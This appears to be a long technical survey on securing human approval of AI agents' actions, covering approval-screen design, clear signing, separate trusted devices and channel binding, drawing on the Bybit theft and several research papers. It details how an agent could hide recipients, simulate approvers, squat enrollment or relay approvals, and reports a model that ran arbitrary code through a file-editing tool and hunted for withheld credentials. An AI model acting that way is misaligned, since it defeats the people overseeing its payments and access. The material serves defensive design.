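At Bybit, the wallet carried out exactly what three valid keys had signed, so action binding did not fail. An agent gateway with perfect binding could lose money in the same way, because a passkey signs a challenge without displaying it, and the approver has to read the details on a web page or in an app. Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge that ASU depends on this page showing the action accurately. The agent can't reach the page, but anyone who compromised the gateway's web server could show one payment and obtain a signature for another. Ledger makes the same point about passkeys in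 general. It has a commercial interest in doing so because it sells devices with trusted displays, but what happened at Bybit supports the claim. An auditor should ask who can change the approval page's code, and whether that takes more than one person.

### Clear signing

Wallet makers call it *blind signing* when a user signs data they can't read, and *clear signing* when the device shows the action in words. The main standard for clear signing, *ERC-7730* (Castillo, Rein and colleagues, 2024), predates the Bybit theft. It proposes a file format, called a descriptor, that specifies how a wallet should display the calls a particular program accepts. With a suitable descriptor, a wallet could show "send 500 dollars to this address" instead of a string of code.

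The theft strengthened the case for clear signing. The security firm Trail of Bits explains in *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) that without it, careful users have to decode the transaction on their computer, compare its digest with the one on the hardware wallet, and then repeat the check on a second computer. The firm calls this an impossible burden.

The Ethereum Foundation (2026) launched clear signing as a shared project in May 2026, with a public registry of descriptors. Anyone can submit a descriptor, independent reviewers attest to its accuracy, and each wallet decides which reviewers to trust. Ledger, which originally wrote the standard, handed its governance to the foundation the same month (Ledger, *The Evolution of Clear Signing*, 2026). Ledger's *ERC-7730 quick reference* describes version 2 of the standard as a draft and says that the registry and Ledger's tools still use version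 1.

Sourcify's *Introduction to ERC-7730* admits that the standard will be hard to extend to millions of programs and dozens of wallets, and Four Pillars, a research firm, notes that it depends on voluntary participation and doesn't guarantee safety. Attackers might also tamper with the descriptions. In *EIP-7730*, the proposal's public discussion thread, one participant objects that a central registry would attract attackers, since anyone who controlled it could mislead users on a massive scale. Independent reviews of the descriptions can address this risk, provided wallets check them.

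Clear signing might have prevented the Bybit theft. A descriptor applies to a specific program, and the attackers had published their program only three days before the theft, so reviewers probably would not have vouched for a description of it. A wallet that inspected the contents of the request could have warned that it could not explain the action. Whether three busy executives would have stopped depends on how often they saw that warning on legitimate transfers, so it is important that descriptors cover the programs those transfers use.

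An agent gateway can describe actions to the approver more easily than a general-purpose wallet can, because its operator chooses which tools the agent can use and can write a description for each one. ASU does this. If a tool has no description, ASU always asks for approval and marks the request on the screen.

### Rules for an approval screen

Most agent software leaves the approval screen to whoever builds the application. Kodathala and colleagues found only one of their ten audited runtimes, OpenClaw, that ships a screen with defences against hidden text. Their attacks suggest the following rules, most of which ASU implements:

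- *Build the screen from the action record.* The Model Context Protocol has a form for asking users questions, and its software passes on whatever text the server supplies. In one test, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical requests, and both went through after the user accepted.
- *Put every recipient in the title.* This includes blind copies, which a description written by the agent can simply omit.
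- *Show the type of each value, and make different actions look different.* The sample screen for Google's AP2 shows the payee's name, which the merchant chooses, while the signed mandate relies on an identifier. Two payees can therefore look the same.
- *Expose characters that don't print.* In one attack the agent put 3,000 blank characters in front of a command that downloads and runs a program, which pushed the command off the screen. ASU replaces the blanks with a marker that gives their number. It also exposes characters that reverse the direction of text, and flags code embedded in a command.
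- *Keep the agent's words out of the labels.* An agent that can choose the name of a field may call it "Verified by client". ASU lists such names in a separate section, each with a fixed prefix.
- *Label the agent's explanation as untrusted, or leave it out.* ASU keeps it closed until the approver opens it.

For the supplier payment, a screen that follows these rules might read:

| Part of the screen | Content |
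|---|---|
| Title | PAY 48,600.00 EUR to the account ending in 9032 (full number shown) |
| Warning | First payment to this account. The supplier on this invoice has an account on file ending in 4417. |
| Paid from | Full number of the company's account |
| Payment reference | The invoice number, in quotation marks |
| Requested by | Accounts agent, this session |
| Expires | 16:53 |
| Agent's explanation (closed) | "Written by the agent. May be false." When opened: the supplier e-mailed a change of bank, and a penalty falls due at 17:00. |
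| Buttons | Refuse (preselected), Approve |

The title omits the supplier's name because the gateway can verify that the money will go to 9032, but has only the agent's claim that this account belongs to the supplier. A title reading "Pay your supplier" would present that claim as fact. The second half of the warning goes beyond ASU, which flags new recipients but does not look up invoices. A gateway can add this part if it can read supplier records that the agent can't edit.

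The deadline is also in the closed section. It may be real, and if the approver never opens the explanation, the company could have to pay a penalty. But putting the deadline there means the approver sees the new account before reading a reason to hurry.

### How much a truthful screen helps

Kodathala and colleagues measured the effect of the screen with AgentDojo, a benchmark that pairs ordinary tasks for an agent with planted instructions meant to divert it. They replayed 609 pairs covering office work, travel, banking and the chat service Slack. In each one, the agent mixed the attacker's actions with the user's and described the attacker's actions as requested by the user.

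The approvers were programs. One compared the screen with the action the task called for and never made a mistake. Another believed the agent's words whenever they were visible. The table shows how often the attack succeeded:

| What the screen shows | Approver who compares it with the task | Approver who trusts the agent's words |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's description only | 54% | 54% |
| The action record and the agent's explanation | 3% | 54% |
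| The action record only | 3% | 5% |
| Payee and amount only | 5% | 18% |

The drop from 54% to 3% is an upper limit on the benefit, since no person compares as reliably as that program. The remaining 3% were actions, such as fetching a web page, that the gateway's policy allowed without approval.

The truthful screen made no difference to an approver who trusts the agent until the researchers removed the explanation. This result follows partly from how the simulated approver was built, but designers of approval screens still have to choose whether to show the explanation. It may contain something the approver needs, such as a supplier's change of bank, but it is also the only part of the screen an attacker can write.

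As the last row of the table shows, copying payment practice directly would hide an e-mail's text and any extra recipients from the approver, because the screen would show only two fields.

### Language models as approvers

Some products now send approval requests to a language model instead of a person. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 models from nine vendors in that role, using 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that looked slightly suspicious. Each model read the user's original request and then one of three versions of the approval request: the agent's description alone, the full screen, or the full screen without the agent's explanation. Including repeats, the models made 6,120 decisions.

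The catch rate rose from 30% with the agent's description to 98% with the full screen. The lowest-scoring model caught 90% with the full screen. In one attack, the user had asked the agent to e-mail a report to their boss, and the agent blind-copied a stranger. All 15 models approved the e-mail when they saw the agent's description but refused it once they could see both recipients.

The false refusal rate also rose, from zero to 16%, mostly because the researchers had filled message bodies with text such as "report placeholder" to avoid using real content. The full screen showed this text, and many models objected that the agent was sending a placeholder instead of the report. Models gave this reason for 88 of the 103 refusals of harmless requests, and without those 88 the rate would have been about 2%. The placeholders don't explain the better catch rate, which would still be 92% if an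 attack counted as missed whenever the model mentioned a placeholder in refusing it.

The models used the real fields when they were given them, and removing the agent's explanation made almost no difference to them. It did make a difference to the simulated approver who trusted the explanation. The models did worst, at 88%, when the attacker's substitute was plausible, such as an account number with two digits swapped.

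These models could check the screen against the user's request, which specified who should receive the message or the money. An approver in an accounts department may not be able to do this. If the agent was told only to pay whatever is due this week, the request doesn't include the correct account number. Even if the screen accurately shows 9032, the approver has nothing to compare it with unless the gateway supplies the account on file.

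### The Verifiable Action Card

Browser agents have a similar problem, because the page they visit can also show false information. In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) built a browser that reads the pending action from the web form itself and displays it in the browser's own frame, where the page can't write. The browser warns the user if their instruction didn't mention the recipient or the amount. Just before the form is submitted, it checks that both still match what the user approved.

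In one scenario, the user asks the agent to save a transfer as a draft. The page's only button is labelled "Save draft" but sends 5,000 to a stranger. An ordinary confirmation takes its wording from the button, so the user sees a request to save the draft. The card shows a transfer, the amount and the stranger's address.

The researchers tested 24 scenarios, 13 of them attacks. Attacks succeeded 78% of the time with no confirmation, 72% with an ordinary confirmation and 0% with the card. Agents completed 78% of the legitimate tasks with the card, compared with 80% with no confirmation, and the card wrongly blocked none of these tasks. The researchers ran the full set of scenarios three times on only two models. The other results come from smaller runs.

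The zeros are limited evidence because the simulated approver refused every action that carried a warning. The experiment shows that the browser raised warnings on the attacks, but not that people would heed them. The legitimate tasks were also easy to tell apart from the attacks, since the user had named any outside recipient in advance. A supplier's genuine change of bank would not fit that pattern, so the card would flag it and the simulated approver would refuse it. The comparison with ordinary confirmations is more informative. It shows that an approval step achieves very little if the page can control the wording.

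### People comparing details

Neither study used human approvers, and both papers say tests with people are still needed. Weng also leaves open whether people would understand a truthful screen.

Older studies suggest that approvers may miss altered details even when they are shown them. In 2008, Mohammed AlZomai and colleagues tested a simulated online bank that sent participants the payment details and a confirmation code by text message. Some messages showed an account number other than the one the participant meant to pay. A substantial share of participants entered the code anyway, and they missed small changes more often than large ones. People have similar trouble with key fingerprints, the long strings that users compare to check that nobody is intercepting their encrypted messages. In 2016, Sergej Dechand and colleagues found that people overlooked more mismatches in strings of digits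 and letters than in sentences encoding the same information.

Little was at stake in these experiments, but higher stakes don't guarantee more care. Zhou didn't check his device when he approved a transfer from a wallet that held more than a billion dollars.

So an approval screen shouldn't rely on people to compare long numbers. The screen should still show the full account number, but software can do the comparison. If the screen shows only the number ending in 9032, the approver has to remember or look up the old account. If it also shows that the account differs from the one on file, they only have to decide whether the change is genuine.

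## Send the request over a channel the agent cannot reach

An accurate approval screen doesn't help if the agent can answer it. If the gateway displays the supplier payment correctly but on a laptop that the agent controls, the agent can press "Approve" itself. The usual remedy is to move the question and the answer to a separate channel, such as an app on the approver's phone. Researchers have worked out which channels are sufficient and found that several popular ones are not.

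### Communicating through a compromised computer

Basin, Radomirović and Schläpfer (2015), in *A Complete Characterization of Secure Human-Server Communication*, studied a person who must reach a remote server through a computer that an attacker controls. Their main examples were online banking and internet voting. The person also has a trusted device, which can be as simple as a sheet of paper. People in this model can read, copy and compare messages and make up random values, but they can't do cryptography. The attacker can read and change anything that passes through the computer. Any links the device has to the person or the server are secure.

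If the person and the server share no secret at the outset, the person can send a secure message in exactly two situations:

- The device can show the person something, and the person has some route to the server.
- The person can enter something into the device, and the device has some route to the server.

The route may run through the compromised computer, so the device doesn't need its own network connection.

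For internet voting, a printed sheet can serve as the separate channel. The election authority gives each voter a sheet with a random code beside each candidate, and the voter types in the code for their choice. The computer can't match that code to a candidate and has no access to the other codes. A company could similarly print a code beside each supplier's account, so that an approver who typed the code for account 4417 would not end up paying account 9032. But the sheet only covers choices printed in advance. It has no code for a supplier's new account, and its codes don't specify the payment amount.

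Basin and colleagues describe a device for arbitrary messages, with a small screen and a key it shares with the server. For the supplier payment, the computer passes the details to the device, which displays them with a short code calculated from the details and the key. The approver checks the details and types the code into the computer. The bank calculates the code for the payment it received and compares the two. If the agent gives the device account 9032, the approver sees 9032. If it gives the device 4417 and sends the bank 9032, the codes don't match.

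This protocol prevents changes to the message, but the computer can still read it. To send an arbitrary secret message, the person has to enter it into the device. Approvals rarely need secrecy, because the agent already has the details of the payment it requested.

### Why a trusted device is necessary

Breckenridge and colleagues proved an impossibility result for the case without a trusted device, where every message passes through the agent's machine. Their proof shows how the agent can simulate the approver.

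Any protocol has to specify what the approver does after agreeing to a request. The agent can run a copy of those instructions with "yes" as the answer and send the resulting replies to the service. The service then receives exactly the messages that a genuine approval would have produced. A usable protocol has to accept those messages, so it accepts them from the agent too, although the real approver never saw a request. The attack works even if the approver can do cryptography, because the approver has no secret that the agent lacks.

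Two apparent ways around this result are a test that only people can pass and a secret agreed in advance. Breckenridge and colleagues note that bot detection is increasingly ineffective against agents. Basin and colleagues prove that a person and a server who share two secret values can communicate securely over any route by using one value to stand for the other, but they consider this of marginal practical interest because each value works only once. An ordinary password is weaker still, because once the approver types it into the agent's machine, the agent can attach it to a different payment.

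### When a trusted device is enough

Basin and colleagues assumed that the device's own links were secure and that it could share keys with the server from the start. Breckenridge and colleagues drop both assumptions. They prove that a secure protocol exists if and only if two conditions hold:

- *Device and approver:* the device can show the approver something the agent can't read, or the approver can give the device an input the agent can't forge.
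- *Device and service:* the device can send the service messages the agent can't forge, or the service can send the device messages the agent can't read.

If the first condition fails, the agent can impersonate the approver by reading whatever the device displays and supplying the answer. If the second fails, it can impersonate the device by registering its own key with the service, which then accepts the agent's signatures as the approver's.

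In a version of the second attack that Kodathala and colleagues call "enrollment squatting", the agent registers a passkey for an approver who doesn't have one yet, then approves its own requests. Their gateway, ASU, prevents this by requiring a one-time token, delivered outside the agent's channels, to register an approver's first passkey. When they removed that requirement from their formal model, the proof software found the attack.

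To prove that the two conditions are enough, Breckenridge and colleagues construct working protocols. For enrolment, the device creates a signing key and sends the public half to the service over a link the agent can't forge. If the only protected link runs the other way, the service sends the device a temporary secret, which the device uses to authenticate its new key.

There are also two ways to approve an action. The approver can enter it into the device, which signs it. Alternatively, the device can display the action with a fresh code on a screen the agent can't read. The approver then types both into the agent's machine, and the device signs only after it receives the matching pair, so a code displayed with the payment to 4417 can't release a payment to 9032.

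The agent can still block or delay messages in all of these protocols. It can't forge an approval, but it could deliver the approval of a payment and withhold the approval to cancel it. Breckenridge and colleagues leave it to the application to handle this selective blocking. For payments, a gateway could avoid part of the problem by contacting the approver's phone directly and letting the approver cancel there.

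### Comparing common devices

A service can't directly check whether a device's links meet these conditions, so it needs evidence. *Attestation* is a signed statement, traceable to the manufacturer, that a key was created inside a genuine device. It can also show whether the owner can copy the key out of the device.

Whether the key can be copied matters because some approvers would like to hand the whole job of approving to the agent. Breckenridge and colleagues call a device's protection weak if it depends on the approver keeping the key private, and strong if the approver can't give the key away. With weak protection, an approver who regrets a payment can blame the agent, and the signature won't settle the dispute.

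The table summarises their assessment, in which a "private" display is one that the agent can't read:

| Device | Display | Input | Key attestation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code by text message or e-mail | Untrusted, because senders are easy to imitate | Typed into the agent's machine | No key | Fails |
| Authenticator app | Shows a code, not the action | Typed into the agent's machine | None | Fails |
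| Push-approval app (Duo Mobile, strictest settings) | Trusted, not private | Fingerprint or face | None the service can check | Fails |
| Security key without a screen | None | Physical button | Yes | Fails |
| Ledger hardware wallet, key derived from the owner's recovery phrase | Trusted and private | Physical buttons | Yes, but the owner can copy the key | Weak |
| Ledger hardware wallet, key locked in the device | Trusted and private | Buttons or touchscreen | Yes | Strong |
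| Countersign phone app | Trusted, not private | Fingerprint or face | Yes | Strong |

A security key is among the best devices for signing in, but it can't secure approvals if it relies on the agent's machine for its display. Pressing its button shows the service that a person agreed, but not what they agreed to, so the button is sufficient only alongside a trusted display. ASU's passkey also can't show what it signs, but the approval page opens on the approver's phone, which Kodathala and colleagues assume the agent doesn't control.

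When a user sets up an authenticator app, the service usually displays the shared secret as a QR code on the computer, where the agent can read it and generate every later code itself.

Push approval comes closer. Breckenridge and colleagues made favourable assumptions about Duo where they couldn't inspect its software, but it still failed on enrolment because the activation code appears on the computer, where an agent could read it and enrol its own key. On Android, Duo might provide strong protection if it rejected keys without attestation and enforced its other settings. The service would still have to trust that Duo had done so, because it receives only "allow" or "deny", not a signed approval that it could show to anyone else.

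The hardware wallet verdicts cover what the devices could support with a purpose-built app, not what Ledger's current apps do. The signers at Bybit also had hardware wallets, but could not tell from them what the transaction would do. Breckenridge and colleagues found only one qualifying product besides their own app and Ledger's devices. It is the Wultra Talisman, a token with a screen and keypad that banks issue to customers.

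World, which lets people prove online that they are human, publishes a package for approving agents' actions. But according to Breckenridge and colleagues, the published version displays a summary written by the agent and doesn't check that the returned proof belongs to the requested action.

### Countersign

Breckenridge and colleagues built Countersign to show that an ordinary phone can provide strong protection. During enrolment, the phone creates a signing key in secure hardware and sends the public half to the service, along with an attestation made in response to a fresh challenge. The service checks that the key belongs to a genuine copy of the app. On Android, it also checks that the operating system is unmodified and that the hardware requires a fingerprint or face scan for every signature.

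To approve a payment, the approver reads it in the app and scans their fingerprint or face. The phone then signs the exact text on the screen. Countersign doesn't accept a tap because software can imitate one. On Android, the app also stops other apps from drawing over the approval screen. The agent may still be able to read the screen through accessibility services, which phone agents commonly use to operate other apps, but that isn't enough to approve a payment.

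The core of the system is small, with about 800 lines of code for the service and 150 for each phone app. Its main weakness is that it relies on the phone's operating system to display the right text. On Android, each approval comes with a fresh integrity check, but the check can't detect tampering that happened after the phone last started. On an iPhone, the service can't tell, at enrolment or later, whether someone has modified the operating system, and the app, not the hardware, enforces the fingerprint or face requirement.

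Android once offered a better display through a feature called Protected Confirmation, which let secure hardware draw the prompt and sign what it had shown, without relying on the operating system. Android dropped the feature because of low adoption and high maintenance costs. Countersign calls for bringing it back and creating an equivalent for iPhones.

### Channels that were not separate

Text messages can be intercepted without the recipient's phone, even though they appear independent of a computer. Banks relied on them for years to confirm transfers. In January 2017, thieves in Germany who already had customers' bank logins redirected the customers' confirmation codes to themselves by abusing SS7, the system that phone companies use to route calls and messages between networks. The operator O2-Telefónica confirmed the attack to the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, which reported it that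 May.

SIM swapping achieves the same result with less technical skill. A fraudster persuades or bribes a phone company to move the victim's number to a new SIM card, then receives the victim's calls and texts. In 2020 Kevin Lee and colleagues at Princeton examined five US prepaid carriers and found that all five used identity checks that attackers could easily defeat.

Agents given access to a user's e-mail inbox have used approval codes sent there. Breckenridge and colleagues reported this to the wallet company Circle, which then added a warning never to give an agent unrestricted access to that inbox. The researchers consider the warning sensible but insufficient, because an agent might still reach the inbox through stored credentials or an open browser session.

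In the fraud against the engineering firm Arup in early 2024, the attackers supplied a channel rather than intercepting one. An employee in Hong Kong received a message about a confidential transaction, apparently from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee was suspicious, but then joined a video call where the finance chief and several colleagues appeared to be present. According to Hong Kong police, the other participants were fakes. The employee made 15 transfers totalling 200 million Hong Kong dollars, about 25 million US dollars, and learned of the fraud only after checking with head office.

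The fraudsters had arranged the call, so it added no independent evidence, although it felt like independent confirmation because it used another medium and showed familiar faces. Agents can make the same mistake. Kodathala and colleagues describe a case from *Agents of Chaos* in which two agents rightly distrusted an e-mail, then tried to verify their owner by asking a possibly compromised chat account to confirm its own authenticity.

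The approver or the service, never the requester, must therefore choose the channel. The gateway should send its request to a device the approver enrolled earlier, and ignore any phone number, link or meeting invitation in the agent's message. To check a request, an approver should open the approval app themselves or use contact details they already had. At Arup, that would have meant calling head office before making the transfers.

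The rule also has to cover changes to those contact details. If the gateway gets the approver's phone number from the staff directory, and the accounts agent can edit that directory, the agent can redirect the request to itself.

### NIST's rules for out-of-band confirmation

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) address several of these failures. They concern signing in, not approving payments, but most of the rules carry over:

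| NIST's rule for sign-in | Consequence for an approval gateway |
|---|---|
| No codes by e-mail, since a password alone may open an inbox and attackers can intercept or reroute messages | Don't send approval codes to an inbox, even one the agent isn't supposed to read |
| Codes over the phone network are "restricted", and services must offer an alternative | Use text messages only as a fallback, if at all |
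| Services should consider warning signs such as a recent SIM change or a number moved to another carrier | Hold a large payment if the approver's number has just moved |
| Changing the registered phone number counts as adding a new authenticator | Protect the change as carefully as the original enrolment |
| A code works once and expires within 10 minutes | The 15 minutes allowed for the supplier payment would be too long |
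| Codes have at least six random digits, with a limit on wrong guesses | The agent can't find a code by trying them all |

NIST has also stopped accepting a common form of push approval in which the user compares a code on the phone with one on the computer and taps "approve". People who receive many requests may approve one without comparing the codes. The user must now transfer the code from one channel to the other, and picking it from a short list doesn't count. NIST's *Change Log* records this stricter rule, but it also records that NIST relaxed another by no longer banning internet phone numbers.

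The code-carrying rule works less well for approving an agent's actions than for signing people in. It is meant to prove that the user is taking part in the session on the computer, but when an agent needs approval, that session may be the agent's own. If the approver reads a code on the phone and types it into the agent's chat, the agent has a valid code and could use it to release whatever it submits next, unless the code works only for the payment shown on the phone. NIST also allows the user to copy a code from the computer into the phone, which avoids giving the agent a usable code. With either method, the phone still has to show the payment.

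### Backchannel approval

Companies that want approvals on a separate device can use an existing protocol, CIBA. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the device where someone uses a service from the device where they give consent. The service contacts the identity provider directly rather than through the user's browser.

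The OpenID Foundation's *Financial-grade API* gives the example of a customer authorising a payment at a shop till or a fuel station. The customer isn't using the merchant's website, so the merchant can't redirect their browser to the bank. An approver whose agent works in the background is in a similar position.

For the supplier payment, the steps would be as follows:

1. The gateway proves its identity to the identity provider and names the approver. It can include a short message describing the payment.
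2. The provider creates the request and returns an identifier, as in Ping Identity's *Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication*.
3. The provider contacts the approver's enrolled device and asks for consent.
4. The gateway waits. According to cidaas' *Initiate CIBA Authentication*, it can either keep asking the provider for the result or wait for a notification and then ask once.
5. If the approver consents, the provider issues a token and the gateway makes the payment.

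The gateway specifies a person, and the provider already has a record of which device belongs to that person. This separation was missing at Arup, where the people asking for the money also arranged the confirmation.

The requester writes the message in step 1, so the gateway should make the request itself and take the message from the action record, not from the agent. A CIBA profile from the identity scheme ConnectID (2026) requires a readable statement of purpose, which prevents blank requests but not false ones.

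CIBA also doesn't guarantee that the approver's device meets Breckenridge and colleagues' two conditions. That depends on how the provider enrols the device and what its app displays.

### Does a second device help?

Kodathala and colleagues tested whether using a phone changes how often attacks succeed. They compared ASU with a version that showed the same trusted screen on the agent's own machine instead of a phone and required no signature. Attacks succeeded equally often against both versions in 137 of 140 combinations of attack and simulated approver, and in every comparison based on AgentDojo. The three exceptions arose because only ASU offered standing permissions.

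They report this as a negative result, but the test could not have shown the phone's main benefit. The simulated attacker controlled the agent but never the machine's display, so the screen was by assumption already out of the agent's reach, which is the protection a phone is meant to provide. The result is consistent with Breckenridge and colleagues' theorems, which require something the agent can't control but allow that to be secure hardware attached to the agent's own machine.

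The experiment shows that a phone adds little if the screen on the agent's machine is trustworthy, but that is hard to ensure when the agent can run commands. Breckenridge and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on early versions of its model Claude Mythos Preview. In one case the model used a tool meant only for editing files to run arbitrary code, and in others it searched the machine for credentials that Anthropic had withheld.

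A phone can also hold the key that signs the approval, which gives the company evidence to show an auditor or a bank. The version without a phone produced no such evidence. The experiment measured only whether attacks succeeded, so it did not account for this difference or test whether people read more carefully on a separate device.

The security benefit of using a phone therefore depends on where the agent runs. If the accounts agent runs on a company server and has no access to the approver's laptop, an approval page on that laptop is already on a separate machine. If the agent works in the approver's own browser, with access to their e-mail and saved passwords, the company should move approvals to a phone or a dedicated device, and check that the approver hasn't installed the same agent on that device.

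## Use challenges and channel binding against replay and relay

A separate device keeps the agent from answering in the approver's place, but the agent may still misuse the approver's real answer. It can replay an old answer or relay a live one from one conversation to another. A fresh challenge stops replay, but relay is harder to stop. One of the best-known authentication protocols was vulnerable to relay for 17 years before anyone published the flaw.

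### The Needham–Schroeder protocol

Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published the protocol in 1978 so that two users of a network, A and B, could each confirm who was at the other end. Of its seven messages, four fetch public keys from a trusted server. The other three do the authentication, with random nonces that serve as challenges:

| Message | Contents | Encryption key | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
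| A to B | A's nonce, A's name | B's public key | Sets a challenge that only B can read |
| B to A | A's nonce, B's nonce | A's public key | Answers A's challenge and sets one for A |
| A to B | B's nonce | B's public key | Answers B's challenge |

When A's nonce comes back, A concludes that B is there, because only B could have decrypted the first message. B concludes the same about A from the third message.

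Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, showed that an intruder could nevertheless pass for A. The intruder is an ordinary user of the network, and the attack begins when A chooses to open a session with them:

1. A sends the intruder a nonce and A's name, encrypted with the intruder's key.
2. The intruder decrypts them, encrypts them again with B's key, and sends them to B while posing as A.
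3. B replies with A's nonce and a new one, encrypted with A's key. The intruder can't read this reply but forwards it to A.
4. The reply looks like the one A expects from the intruder. A decrypts it and returns B's nonce, encrypted with the intruder's key.
5. The intruder reads B's nonce and sends it to B, who now believes that A has opened a session.

The intruder ends up with both nonces. Needham and Schroeder, and later Burrows, Abadi and Needham, had suggested that A and B could include the nonces in later messages to prove who sent them. If B is a bank that accepts this proof, the intruder can include the nonces in a request to transfer 1,000 pounds from A's account, and the request will appear to come from A.

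The intruder didn't break the encryption, and the real A gave a fresh answer to B's challenge. But A thought it was answering the intruder, and nothing in B's reply showed that it came from B. Lowe's repair adds B's name to that reply. If the intruder forwards it, A sees B's name instead of the intruder's and stops. Lowe conjectured that the repaired protocol was safe against any attack that didn't exploit the encryption method itself.

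Burrows, Abadi and Needham had analysed the protocol with their logic but missed the attack because the logic assumes honest participants. The attack requires a dishonest participant whom A is willing to talk to. An AI agent that has gone wrong is in the intruder's position, since the approver talks to it every day.

### An approval that contains only "yes"

Suppose the accounts agent has two requests pending, one for 90 euros of printer paper and one for 48,600 euros to the account ending in 9032. It asks the approver about the paper, receives a "yes", and passes this to the gateway as the answer about the supplier payment. A nonce doesn't prevent this, because the agent can display the supplier payment's nonce beside the description of the paper. Like B, the gateway then receives a fresh answer from the right person, but the approver was answering a different request.

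*Prudent Engineering Practice for Cryptographic Protocols*, which Abadi and Needham published a year before Lowe's attack, gives the general remedy. Its first principle is that "every message should say what it means". A recipient should be able to interpret a message from its contents alone, and a designer should be able to write those contents as a plain English sentence. Lowe's repair follows a narrower principle, which is to name a participant whenever the meaning depends on who they are. Abadi and Needham write that following these guidelines would have prevented many published mistakes but doesn't guarantee a correct protocol.

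One of their examples, a protocol by Woo and Lam, closely resembles an approval service. B checks that A is present by sending A a challenge and asking a trusted server to verify the answer. The server's confirmation contains the challenge but no name. An attacker, C, can open two conversations with B, one as C and one as A, and answer the challenge meant for A under C's own name. The server correctly confirms C's answer, but B matches the challenge to A and concludes that A is present. Putting A's name in the server's confirmation fixes this. A gateway that asks a separate identity service whether the approver consented has the same weakness if the service returns only "approved".

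### From tunnels to channel binding

Naming the participants may not be enough when one security protocol runs inside another. In the early 2000s, network designers wanted to reuse existing sign-in methods, such as the SIM-card check on mobile networks, for new purposes like Wi-Fi access. They ran the old method inside an encrypted tunnel. The tunnel proved the server's identity to the user, and the old method proved the user's identity to the server.

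*Man-in-the-Middle in Tunnelled Authentication Protocols* (Asokan, Niemi and Nyberg, 2002) found that this arrangement could make a sound sign-in method less secure. An attacker opens a tunnel to the Wi-Fi network and receives its SIM-card challenge. Posing as an ordinary mobile network, the attacker sends the same challenge to the victim's phone without a tunnel. The phone answers because the challenge is genuine, and the attacker returns the answer through the tunnel. The Wi-Fi network then gives the attacker a connection in the victim's name. The phone cannot detect the relay because nothing in the old method shows whether it is running inside a tunnel.

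In their 2003 talk *Man-in-the-middle in Tunnelled Authentication*, Asokan, Nyberg and Niemi listed three conditions for the attack: the same credential works with and without the tunnel, the tunnel authenticates only the server, and the keys that protect later traffic don't depend on the user's sign-in. They favoured mixing keys from both protocols, so that someone who had only relayed the answer couldn't compute the final key. This requires the older sign-in method inside the tunnel to produce a key, and it doesn't strengthen a weak method. They called the problem "obvious, at least in hindsight", and blamed it partly on the reuse of credentials, which they considered unavoidable in practice. Companies are also tempted to reuse credentials for approving agents' actions, because their staff already have an app for approving sign-ins.

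RFC 5056, the IETF's 2007 standard on channel binding, generalised the remedy by defining two kinds of identifier that the two sides can compare. A *unique* binding identifies one particular connection, and an *end-point* binding identifies who is at one end of it, for example by the server's public key. With a unique binding, if an impostor relays the phone's answer to the gateway, the answer fails because the phone's connection to the impostor and the impostor's connection to the gateway have different identifiers.

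This works only if an attacker can't give both connections the same identifier. RFC 5056 required this, but tls-unique, the identifier that applications adopted for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, didn't meet the requirement. Altman, Williams and Zhu defined tls-unique in *Channel Bindings for TLS* (2010). Four years later, Bhargavan, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues showed in *Triple Handshakes and Cookie Cutters* that a malicious server could coordinate two connections, one with the victim and one with another server, so that their keys and tls-unique values matched. A response that the victim had tied to the malicious server's connection was then also valid on the other one. The attack worked against fully updated software and didn't break the underlying cryptography.

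The replacement, tls-exporter, derives a 32-byte value from the connection's keys. It is safe with TLS 1.3, which calculates those keys from the complete record of how the two sides set up the connection. However, Whited (2022) warns in *Channel Bindings for TLS 1.3* (RFC 9266) that the value identifies only the connection, not each exchange on it. The standard therefore allows one authentication per connection, after which the application must close it. An approval app that stayed connected all day and handled thirty requests would break this rule. Every answer would carry the same connection identifier, so the app would also have to sign something that identified the request.

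### Why browsers abandoned Token Binding

Channel binding has mostly failed to catch on in web browsers, where it would have protected the most people. After someone signs in, a website usually gives the browser a cookie to send with later requests. Anyone who steals the cookie can use the account without signing in. The IETF's *Token Binding over HTTP* describes how a site could tie cookies to a key in the browser and to the TLS connection, so that a stolen cookie would not work elsewhere.

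The standards were almost finished in August 2018 when Chrome's developers decided to remove Token Binding, which they had never switched on by default. Harper (2018), in *Intent to Remove*, cited little perceived security benefit, high maintenance costs and the risk of breaking websites. The usual argument for Token Binding was that it protected against malware, but Chrome's developers don't try to defend against malware already on the user's computer. It would also have broken browser extensions that legitimately read cookies, and changing Chrome to support them would have let malicious extensions use the bound cookies too. Token Binding had been attempted in fewer than 0.01% of secure requests.

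Engineers from companies that build sign-in systems objected that the usage figure meant little, because users had to find a hidden setting to turn the feature on. They also reported strong customer interest. The objection seems fair, but there were other obstacles to wide adoption. According to text/plain's *Protecting Auth Tokens* (2023), a blog post by a Microsoft product manager who worked on the Edge browser, many web servers didn't support Token Binding. It also failed behind proxies that decrypt traffic to inspect it, which are most common in the heavily regulated companies that wanted the protection. Chrome's early version kept the secret key in an ordinary file next to the cookies, where malware could steal both. Microsoft brought the feature back in Edge with better key storage, but later removed it as well.

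Its successor, Device Bound Session Credentials, ties a session to a key in the computer's security hardware instead of to a connection. The site issues short-lived cookies, and the browser must prove it still holds the key to get new ones, so stolen cookies soon expire. In *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026) announced its release in Chrome for Windows in April 2026. They report a significant reduction in session theft but give no figure. According to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026), the feature has been on by default for Google Workspace customers since May.

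The main limitation for an approval gateway is one that text/plain describes for Token Binding. Malware on the user's computer can't steal a bound cookie for use elsewhere, but it can use the cookie through the user's own browser. An agent working in the approver's browser can do the same, so a gateway should ask for a new signature for each approval rather than accept a click in a signed-in session.

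### How WebAuthn ties a signature to a site

Passkeys take a simpler approach, in which the signature names the website instead of the connection. The standard behind them is W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), known as WebAuthn. When someone registers a passkey, the authenticator, which may be a phone or a security key, creates a key pair that belongs to that site. Suppose the gateway's approval page is at approvals.example. Signing then takes four steps:

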